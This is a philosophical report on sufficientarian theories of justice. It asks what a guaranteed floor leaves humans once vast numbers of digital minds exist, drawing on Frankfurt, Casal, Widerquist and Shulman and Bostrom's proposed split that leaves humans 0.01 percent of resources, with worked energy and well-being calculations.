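# What a Guaranteed Floor Leaves Humans Without: Sufficiency, Surplus and Digital Minds

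## What a guaranteed floor is and why it can leave a surplus unprotected

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in political philosophy on which justice is mainly a matter of everyone having enough. The idea is also common in everyday politics, where people who disagree bitterly about taxing the rich often agree that the state should meet its citizens' basic needs and give them adequate healthcare and schooling. A floor puts the idea into practice by guaranteeing that nobody in a protected group falls below a stated level. Examples include a minimum income and a right to emergency treatment regardless of ability to pay.

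Philosophers have mostly discussed floors for societies made up only of humans. Some now consider a world where humans live alongside a far larger number of minds that run on computers. A floor for humans in that world might cost very little and be generous by present standards. But it would leave open who gets the surplus, which is whatever remains once everyone has enough. The surplus could include most of the output of an economy much larger than today's and, eventually, the resources of other stars. Whether humans have any claim to it depends on why having enough matters.

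### Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

The modern debate starts with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Frankfurt was arguing against economic egalitarianism, the doctrine that it is desirable for everyone to have the same income and wealth. He thought poverty disturbs us because poor people have too little, rather than because others have more. Once nobody has too little, on his view, the remaining gaps between richer and poorer do not matter morally. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, uses this position as a model for working out what sufficientarians in general believe.

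Part of Frankfurt's case rests on scarcity. If ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and there are only forty units, all ten will die with equal shares of four, but giving five units to each of eight people would save them. Frankfurt's alternative to equality was to ensure that as many people as possible have enough.

Frankfurt also worried that a preoccupation with equality distracts people from the question they ought to ask, which is how much their own lives, with their particular aims and attachments, require. Someone who wants as much as other people have must look at what others have to decide how much to want.

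His "enough" is more than bare survival. In the passage that *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012) quotes, a person has enough money when he is content with having no more than he has, or when it would be reasonable for him to be content. Such a person can still welcome a windfall, but he cannot reasonably blame his dissatisfactions on having too little money. On this test, if far richer neighbours arrive, that does not by itself push him below the line, because their wealth does not change what his own life requires.

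Frankfurt reissued the essay, slightly revised, in his short book *On Inequality* (2015). Weithman (2016), in a review, expected some readers to wish that Frankfurt had updated it. Most importantly, Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) had since split the doctrine into two claims that a person can accept or reject separately. The positive thesis is that it is especially important to bring people up to the threshold, the level of welfare, resources or capabilities at which someone has enough. The negative thesis is that no distributive reasons apply above the threshold.

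Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, judge that virtually all sufficientarians accept the positive thesis and that a large part also accept the negative thesis. Pure sufficientarianism accepts both and adds no other distributive principle. Mixed versions keep the positive thesis and add a principle for the surplus, such as equality or extra weight for whoever is worse off. Shields's shift thesis leaves room for mixed views because it holds that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, but do not necessarily end. A pure and a mixed sufficientarian can therefore support the same floor and disagree about how to distribute everything above it.

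*Why not More Equality?*, an essay on Shields's work, distinguishes indifference, which denies that inequality above the threshold matters, from agnosticism, which takes no position on it. The essay places Shields among the agnostics.

 The pure sufficientarian is indifferent in the full sense: having looked at the surplus, he sees no distributive question there.

### The parts of a threshold

Theorists who agree that there is a threshold can mean very different things by it. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, divides the concept into the threshold's level, what makes reaching it valuable, and the rules for allocating benefits above and below it.

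The level is a point on a scale of some good. An absolute threshold is the same whatever others have, and Timmer's example is the calories a body needs to stay alive. A relative threshold depends on the actual distribution, as when a government draws the poverty line at some fraction of median income. The choice matters more than usual if most minds are digital. A threshold at median resources would depend on what the typical mind has, and if that mind needs few resources to run, the threshold could be lower than what a human body needs.

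The value of reaching the threshold may be intrinsic, instrumental or both. Someone might support a basic-needs guarantee because a decent life is worth having, or only because hungry people threaten social stability. A guarantee that exists only to preserve stability is less secure when the people it protects are less able to cause unrest, and a small human minority might have little ability to do so.

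Timmer distinguishes several kinds of allocation rule. A headcount principle directs us to maximise the number of people who reach the threshold. Taken alone, it has ugly results. Shields imagines a threshold of 100 units, with one person at 99 and another at 1. Headcounting favours giving one unit to the first person over giving 98 to the second. Range principles govern distribution above or below the threshold, and they can differ between the two. Priority rules settle conflicts between the other principles.

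Priority can be lexical or weighted. Under lexical priority, no benefit above the threshold, however large, outweighs any benefit below it. Under weighted priority, benefits below the threshold count for more, but a large enough benefit above it can still outweigh them. In these terms, the negative thesis combines lexical priority for benefits below the threshold with a range principle that is indifferent between all distributions above it. The lexical priority gives people below the threshold very strong protection, but the range principle protects no one.

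### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), the most influential treatment of what such minds could claim, defines a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea descends from Robert Nozick's "utility monster" of 1974, an imaginary creature that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would have to give it everything.

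Nozick invented the utility monster to make an argument. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something like it, and they list nine ways to do so, several of which require nothing exotic.

Copying is the simplest way digital minds could have a very large claim. Given the hardware, software can be copied exactly and almost instantly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could fit into a fraction of one lifetime. Even if each copy had only an ordinary claim, a very large number of them would together have an extraordinary one.

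Low upkeep is another. A digital mind needs no housing or transport, does not fall ill, and can satisfy many of its wants with virtual goods. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life.

Digital minds could also run much faster than ours. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Such a mind could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running faster requires more hardware, at first roughly in proportion, so more money keeps buying more experience, whereas human spending on longevity soon meets the limits of the body.

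Experts can only guess how likely any of this is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that they will exist at some point, with a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. If the first one is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would take five years to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that individual super-beneficiaries, with over a thousand times a human's capacity, would account for much of the total within the first decade. If they are right, the early pressure on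 human shares would come from the number of digital minds.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already find digital minds plausible or important. A broader sample gives some reassurance about the long run. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median estimates were a 1% chance that AI systems had subjective experience at that time, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Their question set no minimum capacity for welfare, which makes it easier to say yes. Philosophers and scientists surveyed by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers were more doubtful. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 39% of them picked future AI systems as a group with some conscious members and 6% picked current ones, though the question offered no agnostic option.

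The number of digital minds is even harder to forecast. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) bases one estimate on demand for mind-like products and another on growth in computing capacity. Both make large populations look likely in the coming decades.

The rest of this report assumes, without argument, that some digital minds have moral status. Whether any machine could have it is a separate dispute.

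### The unprotected surplus

If super-beneficiaries exist, the choice between lexical and weighted priority has practical consequences. Suppose a month of life is equally good for a human and for a digital mind. At the ratio of 120 to one, a unit of energy can give one month to a human who lacks enough or 120 months to digital minds who already have enough. Someone who gives benefits below the threshold 100 times as much weight will still give the energy to the digital minds. At a weight of 200 the human gets it, but only until engineers halve the energy needed to run a digital mind, which raises the ratio to 240 to one. Under lexical priority, the human gets the energy whatever the ratio, which is the best reason for a vulnerable minority to want it.

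Even so, a guaranteed floor protects humans only against claims from those above the threshold. Digital minds below it, of which there could be a great many, compete with humans on equal terms. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that covers both groups. If digital minds multiply freely, an equal stipend must shrink until humans cannot live on it. Allocating the money by benefit would not protect humans either, since it would fund a year for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Frankfurt's own rule of maximising the number who have enough would likewise favour whoever needs the least to reach that point. Keeping a floor for humans would then require limits on digital reproduction, preferential treatment for humans, or a combination of the two.

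The puzzle about the surplus arises in a more fortunate world, where somebody has solved that problem:

1. Every human has enough.
2. Every digital mind has enough.
3. A vast surplus remains.
4. On pure sufficientarianism, humans have no claim of distributive justice to any of it.

Digital minds have no such claim to the surplus either, so the view is even-handed in principle, but in practice something else will decide who gets it. If markets or bargaining decide, the surplus goes to whoever is more productive or more powerful. If the aim is to produce as much well-being as possible, it goes to super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom consider a division that leaves humans 0.01 percent of all resources, and a pure sufficientarian could not call that unjust so long as 0.01 percent is enough. A sufficientarian could still object to a broken promise or a theft, because the negative thesis rules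 out only distributive reasons. But those objections apply only if humans already own something or have been promised it.

The indifference objection to sufficientarianism, which bears directly on the fourth line, is that sufficientarians wrongly ignore inequality once everyone has enough. Casal, for example, holds that a division of luxuries can be unfair even when nobody who loses out is in need.

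The shift objection, which Timmer calls the no-threshold objection, is that nothing about having enough explains why the weight of someone's claims should change at that point. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version is that a small change in the morally relevant facts should not produce a large change in what we ought to do.

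## A proposed split: 99.99 percent for digital minds, 0.01 percent for humans

If minds that can copy themselves could claim a universal basic income, the payment would quickly shrink until humans could not live on it.

Suppose a government collects 80 terawatts of power, about four times what humanity uses now, and shares it equally. Energy is convenient to share in this example because humans and computers both need it. Each of 8 billion humans gets 10 kilowatts, a little more than the average American uses today. Then a billion digital minds join the scheme and double their number every month. In under five months, each share drops to 2.5 kilowatts, today's world average. In under ten months, it drops to 100 watts, about what a human body needs as food, with nothing left for growing the food or heating a house. If the energy that supports one human today would run 120 digital minds, the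 ratio Shulman and Bostrom use for illustration, a digital mind needs only about 21 watts, so a 100-watt share lets it live well and still leaves enough to make copies.

Wages could make this worse. If companies keep producing digital minds until each one earns barely enough to cover its running costs, wages fall towards that level, which may be too little for a human to live on. Humans would then depend on the basic income just as the number of claimants grew enormously. Shulman and Bostrom call the resulting claims on transfer payments "effectively insatiable".

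*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay written for the consultancy Arb Research, includes the objection that a government need not pay everyone the same. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that other people do not, and few of us think that unfair. If humans need more energy than digital minds do, a higher payment for humans may be equally acceptable.

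That is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't keep the guarantees within the power budget. If every digital mind is entitled to 21 watts and their number is unlimited, the total power they are entitled to is unlimited too. In the example above, reserving 10 kilowatts for each human uses up all 80 terawatts before the first digital mind gets anything.

So the floor can last only if someone limits the number of claimants. Shulman and Bostrom think we would accept such limits for ourselves. They imagine that humans could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Some people would have far more children than they could support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies would probably require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to cover a child's needs, or issue permits under a quota. If those rules would be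 fair to humans with reactors, similar rules may be fair to digital minds.

### How a floor becomes a ceiling

Without limits on copying, lexical priority is dangerous for humans who are comfortably above the floor. They must give up whatever they have above it as long as anyone remains below it and would benefit from more resources.

This could happen in a world with no digital minds at all. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, derived it from three factual assumptions, which he thought uncontroversial and did not try to prove:

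- Society can give every healthy person enough income.
- Society cannot prevent or cure every illness, disability, accident and crime that pushes someone below the threshold, even if it spends everything it has on trying.
- Spending more on health and safety would still relieve suffering and bring more people up to the threshold.

His main example is a speed limit. Lowering it by one mile an hour adds a trivial amount of time to each driver's trips, and crashes kill or maim slightly fewer people. If slower traffic pushes a few people into poverty, the state can compensate them with money, which it cannot do for the dead. So lexical priority requires the cut. The same reasoning applies to each further cut until the roads are completely safe, nobody drives, or the damage to the economy puts more people below the threshold than safer roads keep above it.

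Widerquist then discusses an example that sufficientarians like, from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Crisp asks whether society should relieve the pain of a few badly off people or give one chocolate each to a very large number of rich people, and he thinks it should relieve the pain however many people would get a chocolate. Widerquist points out that transporting chocolate sometimes injures people, so anyone who applied Crisp's judgement consistently would have to close down the chocolate industry. Widerquist thinks the example is persuasive because it presents a single choice. A society's budget is a long series of such choices, and losses that are trivial one at a time add up to the loss of everything above the threshold.

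Widerquist thinks sufficientarians can't leave out illness and accidents and apply the threshold only to income, because sufficiency is about how well a person's life goes overall, and illness can ruin a life as thoroughly as poverty can. He also considers having two thresholds, a low one that gets strong priority and a high one above which nothing counts. The high threshold then becomes the ceiling. Between the two, small benefits to enough people can again outweigh a large benefit to one person in need, which is the result sufficientarians wanted to rule out. He also asks why they should want a way out, since someone who believes that consumption above the threshold is unimportant to justice ought to be willing to give it up.

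The argument is weakest in assuming that need will never run out. Better medicine and safer machines might one day make human need so rare that helping the remaining cases would take very little from everyone else. We can't hope for the same with digital minds, because the amount of need depends on how many copies somebody decides to make. Shulman and Bostrom describe another source of need. If developers treat digital minds the way they treat software now, they may delete a mind as soon as a better version exists. Vast numbers of mature minds would then live very short lives, although they could have lived long ones. Anyone who thinks that a person who dies young has had less than enough would have to give all these minds longer lives before letting humans keep any luxuries.

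Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, objects to lexical priority on different grounds. His excessiveness objection is that giving people enough matters, but lexical priority makes it override too much else. He sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever good is at stake and describes four choices. In each, lexical priority requires the option in the last column.

| What lexical priority overrides | Option it rejects | Option it requires |
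|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Hard workers at 200, willing idlers at 99 | Hard workers at 100, willing idlers at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One person at 300, two at 100 |

The choice about numbers has the same result if the ten people are ten billion. The choice about distribution above the threshold is a problem even for mixed sufficientarians, because their extra principle for the surplus takes effect only when nobody below the threshold can be helped. It does not apply while one person is at 99.

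A sufficientarian can answer that the alternative is worse. If small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a great harm to one, then perhaps a television station should let a worker in its transmitter room go on suffering electric shocks so that millions can watch the World Cup final. Knight agrees that we should stop the shocks, but thinks the case is misleading, partly because we picture one particular victim and an anonymous crowd. He instead considers an airport that wants to replace a shabby terminal. Ten million passengers a year would have shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. He thinks it is permissible to build the terminal, and most societies evidently agree, since they regularly build such things.

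Knight suggests that sufficientarians switch to weighted priority, but the weight is hard to choose. If each unit below the threshold counts 101 times as much as a unit above it, the option with both people at 100 scores 20,200 and the option with people at 200 and 99 scores 20,199, so the view still requires the result he finds absurd. Any weight under 100 reverses the ranking.

This would not protect the human surplus from the claims of digital minds in need. Knight's cases about size and numbers compare a tiny gain for someone below the threshold with large gains for people above it. With digital minds, those below the threshold have the larger gain, because energy that makes a rich human slightly more comfortable could keep 120 digital minds alive. Even someone who gave no extra weight to the needy would send the energy to the digital minds. To keep anything above the floor, humans need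 a rule or an agreement that settles their share in advance.

### Policies A, B and C

Shulman and Bostrom propose such a settlement. They compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and super-beneficiaries:

- Policy A gives humans 100%.
- Policy B gives super-beneficiaries 100%.
- Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, B is best and C is about 99.99% as good. Super-beneficiaries can turn extra resources into extra copies of themselves, so the well-being they produce should be roughly proportional to the resources they have. Giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources therefore reduces the well-being by about a ten-thousandth.

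Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the economy many orders of magnitude richer than it is today. If both estimates are right, each side should be glad to avoid a fight. If A and B are equally likely, C gives humans 90% of what they could hope for and the utilitarian 99.99%, where each would otherwise have an even chance of getting everything. They add that C is a hedge for people who are unsure which moral view is correct, and that it suits a world where people hold different ones.

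How hard humans should bargain depends on the 90% figure. If C is worth 90% of A to them, and B is worth nothing, they should refuse C only if they are more than 90% sure of getting A. If C is worth only 0.01% of A, they should refuse it whenever their chance of getting A is better than one in 10,000.

### What 0.01 percent of the Sun would buy

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Collecting all of it would take an enormous swarm of solar panels in space, but the figure is a simple measure of the power one star offers. The table divides it among 8 billion humans.

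| Arrangement | Power per person | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 2.5 kilowatts | 1 part in 19 trillion |
| Floor of 10 kilowatts | 10 kilowatts | 1 part in 5 trillion |
| Policy C | 4.8 terawatts | 1 part in 10,000 |
| Policy A | 48,000 terawatts | All of it |

Under C, each person would control about a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses now. People could not use it all on Earth, because the total would be more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet, and the heat would destroy it. They would have to use nearly all of it elsewhere, on things like computation, habitats in space or projects of their own.

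The floor of 10 kilowatts would be generous by the standards of most of the world and would take almost none of the available resources. The human share under C is about 475 million times larger. A pure sufficientarian who thinks 10 kilowatts is enough has no objection, as a matter of distributive justice, if humans get the floor instead of C. This matters a good deal in a negotiation, because the utilitarian on the other side has a slight reason to offer only the floor, and the pure sufficientarian, arguing for the humans, has no justice-based reason to ask for more.

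### Is C 90 percent as good as A?

The Arb Research essay criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for giving no calculation for the 90%. Their reasoning is presumably that money matters less the more of it a person has. The essay also mentions Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste", which allowed that future technology might give humans new and expensive ways to reach very high well-being. The two papers lean in opposite directions, but both are tentative, so they do not contradict each other.

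Whether the figure holds depends on how welfare rises with resources, and three simple curves give very different answers. In each case below, the gain is the improvement over today's 2.5 kilowatts per person, and the human population stays at 8 billion.

**Linear.** If twice the energy always brings twice the welfare, C gives humans 0.01% of A's gain, however many stars there are.

Suppose welfare is logarithmic in energy, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. With one star, A is about 13.3 tenfold steps above today's average. C is always four steps behind A, because 0.01% is one ten-thousandth, so it is 9.3 steps above today and gets 70% of A's gain. With 10²² stars, A is 35.3 steps up and C is 31.3, which is 89%. Reaching 90% would take about 5 × 10²⁶ stars like the Sun, about 500 times the top of the usual range of estimates for the observable universe (10²² to 10²⁴). Counting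 from 100 watts, the power in a person's food, instead of today's average makes little difference, giving 73% with one star.

**Bounded.** Human welfare may have a maximum that it can approach but never pass. Suppose welfare is x/(x + 100), where x is power per person in kilowatts, so that a person reaches half the maximum at 100 kilowatts. Then C is within a few parts in a hundred million of A. C stays above 90% of A unless the halfway point is higher than about 500 gigawatts per person, which is 200 million times what people use now.

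| Share of A's gain that humans get | C, one star | C, 10²² stars | 10-kilowatt floor, one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01% | 0.01% | Almost nothing |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 89% | 5% |
| Bounded, halfway at 100 kilowatts | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 7% |

The claim is true by a wide margin on the bounded curve, slightly too high on the logarithmic one, and far off on the linear one. But a negotiator with logarithmic preferences should still accept C with one star unless they are at least 70% sure of winning everything.

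The last column is less reassuring, because under both of the curves that make C attractive, the floor gives humans a small fraction of what C gives them. Some sufficientarians would reply that the threshold belongs at the point where more resources can no longer improve a person's life in any way that matters to justice, so humans at the floor would have no use for the surplus. On the bounded curve above, though, 10 kilowatts is far below that point. A floor at 99% of the maximum would need about 10 megawatts per person, a thousand times more. Providing that for everyone would still take only about one part in 5 billion of the Sun's output. If human welfare is bounded, the case for a much higher floor is very strong because it would use so little of the available energy.

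### Income and happiness

Research on income gives some evidence about which curve is right, at least over the range of incomes that people have now. For years the best-known finding was Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 report that emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. The data came from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them to rate how they felt at that moment, usually three times a day for several weeks.

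Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that average happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income. Happiness stops improving at about $100,000 only for the least happy 15 to 20% of people. The researchers suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rises faster above $100,000 than below it.

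Other studies point to the same curve. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (2013) found a roughly logarithmic relationship both between and within countries, with no sign of satiation. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, algorithms that were free to fit a curve of any shape produced one close to logarithmic.

Killingsworth has since compared the life satisfaction of more than 33,000 working Americans with that of millionaires around the world and people on the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. Low earners averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale and the wealthiest groups close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. CBS News put the wealth of one of the rich groups at $3 million to $7.9 million. These studies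 have not found a point where more money stops being associated with more satisfaction.

This is evidence against the idea that human welfare levels off near a modest floor, but it only weakly supports the 90% claim. The studies compare different people at one time, so they cannot show that extra money caused the extra happiness. The differences are also small. In the 2023 analysis, median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or roughly four points for each tenfold increase. If the same line continued and energy worked like income, C would add 38 points with one star and A would add 54. With 10²² stars, A would add 144 points, more than the whole scale. Either the curve bends or the scale stops measuring what people care about. If the curve bends because there is a limit to how good a person can feel, C comes out closer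 to A than the logarithmic estimate suggests.

A more serious problem is that income may matter mainly as a sign of rank. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) used surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, well-being was more strongly associated with a person's national income rank than with the income itself. When the analysis pooled the countries and included both measures, absolute income was no longer a statistically significant predictor of how people rated their lives. Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top was associated with about one extra point on a 0-to-10 scale.

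The result is sensitive to some choices. Absolute income became significant again when the researchers removed their controls for national conditions such as health spending, and rank stopped being significant when they adjusted incomes for household size. Still, because growth cannot raise everybody's rank, the result would help to explain Richard Easterlin's observation that Americans' average life satisfaction showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth. *Economic development and emotional well-being* lists social comparison as one possible explanation for that observation.

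If income benefits people mostly by raising their rank, the logarithmic curve is the wrong way to compare A with C. A person with 4.8 terawatts would be far richer than anyone alive today but poor next to whoever controls the other 99.99%. No survey can yet show whether humans would compare themselves with digital minds at all.

### Wants that do not run out

People also want things other than happiness. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that self-interested wants typically satiate quickly, so that each extra unit of resources soon adds much less than the last. But they think self-interested wants that never satiate are coherent. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or want as many happy copies of himself as possible. Others might collect galaxies the way people collect coins, or want larger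 works of art than their rivals have.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also look at what rich people do now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return earns $800 billion a year. They give away around $50 billion of that, or about 6%. If people quickly ran out of things to want for themselves, we might expect billionaires to give away far more. But some may be saving, or may care about controlling their companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the figure only "weakly suggests" that much greater wealth would not lead people to spend a larger fraction on others. They expect new technology to create more ways for people to spend money on themselves.

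Even a very weak linear want could overturn the 90% claim. A person with logarithmic preferences might also have a linear want that values each extra 10¹⁵ watts as much as one tenfold step. At today's consumption, this want is worth less than a trillionth as much as the person's other preferences, so no survey or experiment on people with present-day incomes could detect it. It is still negligible under C with one star. Under A it is worth 47.5 steps, more than three times everything else combined, so C provides only 15% of A's gain instead of 70%.

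For the same reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the timing of a bargain matters. People who bargain now, while they still lack things they badly want, might be happy with a deal that gives them those things and little else. Once they are very rich, their remaining desires will mostly be ones that never satiate, and a small share will no longer come close to satisfying them. So C would be easiest to agree on early, but that would commit people to a share that they or their descendants might later think much too small.

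But MacAskill and Moorhouse are also among the strongest advocates of something like C. They argue that when a moral view can be satisfied with a small fraction of cosmic resources, we should aim to provide that fraction. In their example, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get every other galaxy that anyone can reach, so both sides get almost everything they want. In MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), he and Moorhouse count a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. By that standard, C would be near-best for humans with bounded preferences but would fall just short for those with logarithmic preferences, even if they had a share in 10²² stars.

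### Whether the deal would be kept, and whether it would be right

Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to make sure that neither side tramples the other afterwards than to describe a future where both do well. Before any digital minds exist, humans and utilitarians can see that C is a good compromise. Once they exist, digital minds may be the overwhelming majority, and they may think and act much faster than humans. If every mind has a vote, that majority will control taxes, transfer payments and property law. Changing the voting rules could slow this down. For instance, someone who makes copies of himself might have to share his one vote with them, a rule Shulman and Bostrom think humans would adopt if they could duplicate themselves. But it would not help against a majority that already had votes of its own.

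MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about enforcement, because they think superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break, which would let parties deal with each other without trust. They are much less hopeful about threats. A group that cares little about human welfare could threaten to harm humans to extort part of their 0.01%, and the humans would be worse off whether they gave in or refused. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system able to prevent this would be acceptable to everyone and would last.

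As a solution, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who are well off and want to keep the arrangement going, including when they design their successors. The deal would then depend on what the majority wants rather than on humans' ability to enforce it.

They propose two principles for judging whether that would be permissible. The first is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials. The second is that such beings have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways. The Arb Research essay notes that the first principle applies only to beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept it and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

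If digital minds matter, the test of how we treat them is whether we would accept the same treatment of humans in their position. Limits on copying seem to pass this test. A permanent human share above the floor is harder to defend, especially if some digital minds have less than enough. At 21 watts each, 0.01% of the Sun's output would run nearly two sextillion digital minds. Under lexical priority, humans could not keep that share as long as it could bring even one digital mind up to the threshold. Shulman and Bostrom defend the privilege as a sensible compromise, whether or not it is ideal in theory. They compare it to the protection societies already give minorities who are expensive to support.

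They are wary of justifying it by loyalty to our own kind. People have used similar reasoning to excuse the oppression of many human groups, although states do spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Favouring those close to us also would not clearly favour humans, because a digital mind that works as someone's assistant or adviser may be a bigger part of that person's life than a stranger on the other side of the world.

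That leaves the question of whether it is wrong to build minds so that they will agree. Parents and schools teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to editing embryos for the same purpose, because it bypasses the child's judgement. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences in the case of digital minds. Parents can leave human reproduction to its natural default, while a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences and might as well choose ones with good results. Also, an engineered human might have deeper desires that conflict with the implanted one, while designers might be able to give a digital mind a mild concern for humans without causing it inner conflict.

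Those differences may show that such minds would not suffer from their design, but they do not show that the minds' agreement makes the arrangement fair. The same engineers could produce minds that just as sincerely endorsed policy A, which gives them nothing.

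## The rich and the super-rich: the objection that floors ignore inequality above them

If pure sufficientarianism is right, humans who got a modest floor while digital minds got everything else would have no complaint of distributive justice. Philosophers have debated the indifference objection to this view largely through invented examples. Two of the best known are about wine and a hospital.

### The Beverly Hills case

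Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, asks us to choose between giving fine wine to ten people he calls the Rich and giving it to 10,000 people he calls the Super-rich. The labels refer to how well each person's life is going, not how much money they have.

| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 80 | 90 |
| Lafite 1982 for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Latour 1982 for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

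Crisp designed the example as an objection to prioritarians, who hold that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. On the simple version he starts with, raising someone from 1 to 2 scores 100 points, raising someone from 2 to 3 scores 99, and so on down to 1 point for raising someone from 100 to 101, the top level. In his chocolate example from the previous section, lifting ten people in pain from 1 to 51 scores 37,750, but giving a chocolate to each of 15,000 people at level 98 scores 45,000, so on this version giving the chocolates is better.

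A prioritarian can avoid that result by saying that the number of beneficiaries counts for less the better off they are. But a discount steep enough to favor helping the ten people in pain might also favor giving the wine to ten Rich people over 10,000 Super-rich people, which Crisp finds absurd. He concludes that the worse off have no priority when everyone involved is this well off.

I wouldn't rest the argument on the choice between the ten Rich and the 10,000 Super-rich, because a prioritarian who does not discount numbers would also give the wine to the Super-rich, by about 210,000 points to 400. To test whether priority has disappeared, the two groups must be the same size and gain the same amount. Crisp considers that version too, and he still sees nothing to be said for favouring the Rich. This is a bolder claim because the difference in numbers no longer supports it.

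Crisp's explanation uses an imaginary impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off. This compassion determines who has a claim to priority, and it stops once someone has enough. The spectator would still want to give a flourishing person a painkiller for a bad headache, but he counts that as ordinary benevolence.

### Casal's hospital

In an example Timmer quotes from Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough", a hospital already provides every patient with enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation that includes spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best films in the world, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair, and it is hard to disagree.

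The two examples differ in ways that matter. Nobody can divide Crisp's wine between the groups, but the hospital could easily have shared its meals and films. The administrators also have a duty to all their patients, and they had no reason for favoring the ones they chose. If they had given the films to the patients who would enjoy them most, the decision would not have been arbitrary, though the other patients might still have felt cheated.

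The surplus in a world of digital minds can be divided, like the donation, but a utilitarian who gives all of it to super-beneficiaries has a reason, which the administrators lacked. Whether the surplus resembles a donation at all depends on where it comes from. Sunlight that nobody has collected resembles one, but goods that digital minds make by their own work are more like meals that some of the patients cooked for themselves.

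Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them, according to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007). Defenders of indifference to inequality above the floor have several answers. According to Timmer, David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen find it plausible to ignore inequality once people are free from duress, and Philipp Kanschik points out that an indifferent sufficientarian can still support progressive taxes. Such taxes would help pay for a floor but would give humans no claim to the surplus left over.

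Nielsen also defends sufficiency by appealing to satiable values, which we can satisfy completely. For example, someone who has eaten enough does not need more food. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, agrees that needs are satiable, but adds that once we have fed a hungry stranger, we may still have egalitarian, prioritarian or utilitarian reasons to do more for him. If she is right, satisfying one kind of claim completely does not show that no other claims remain.

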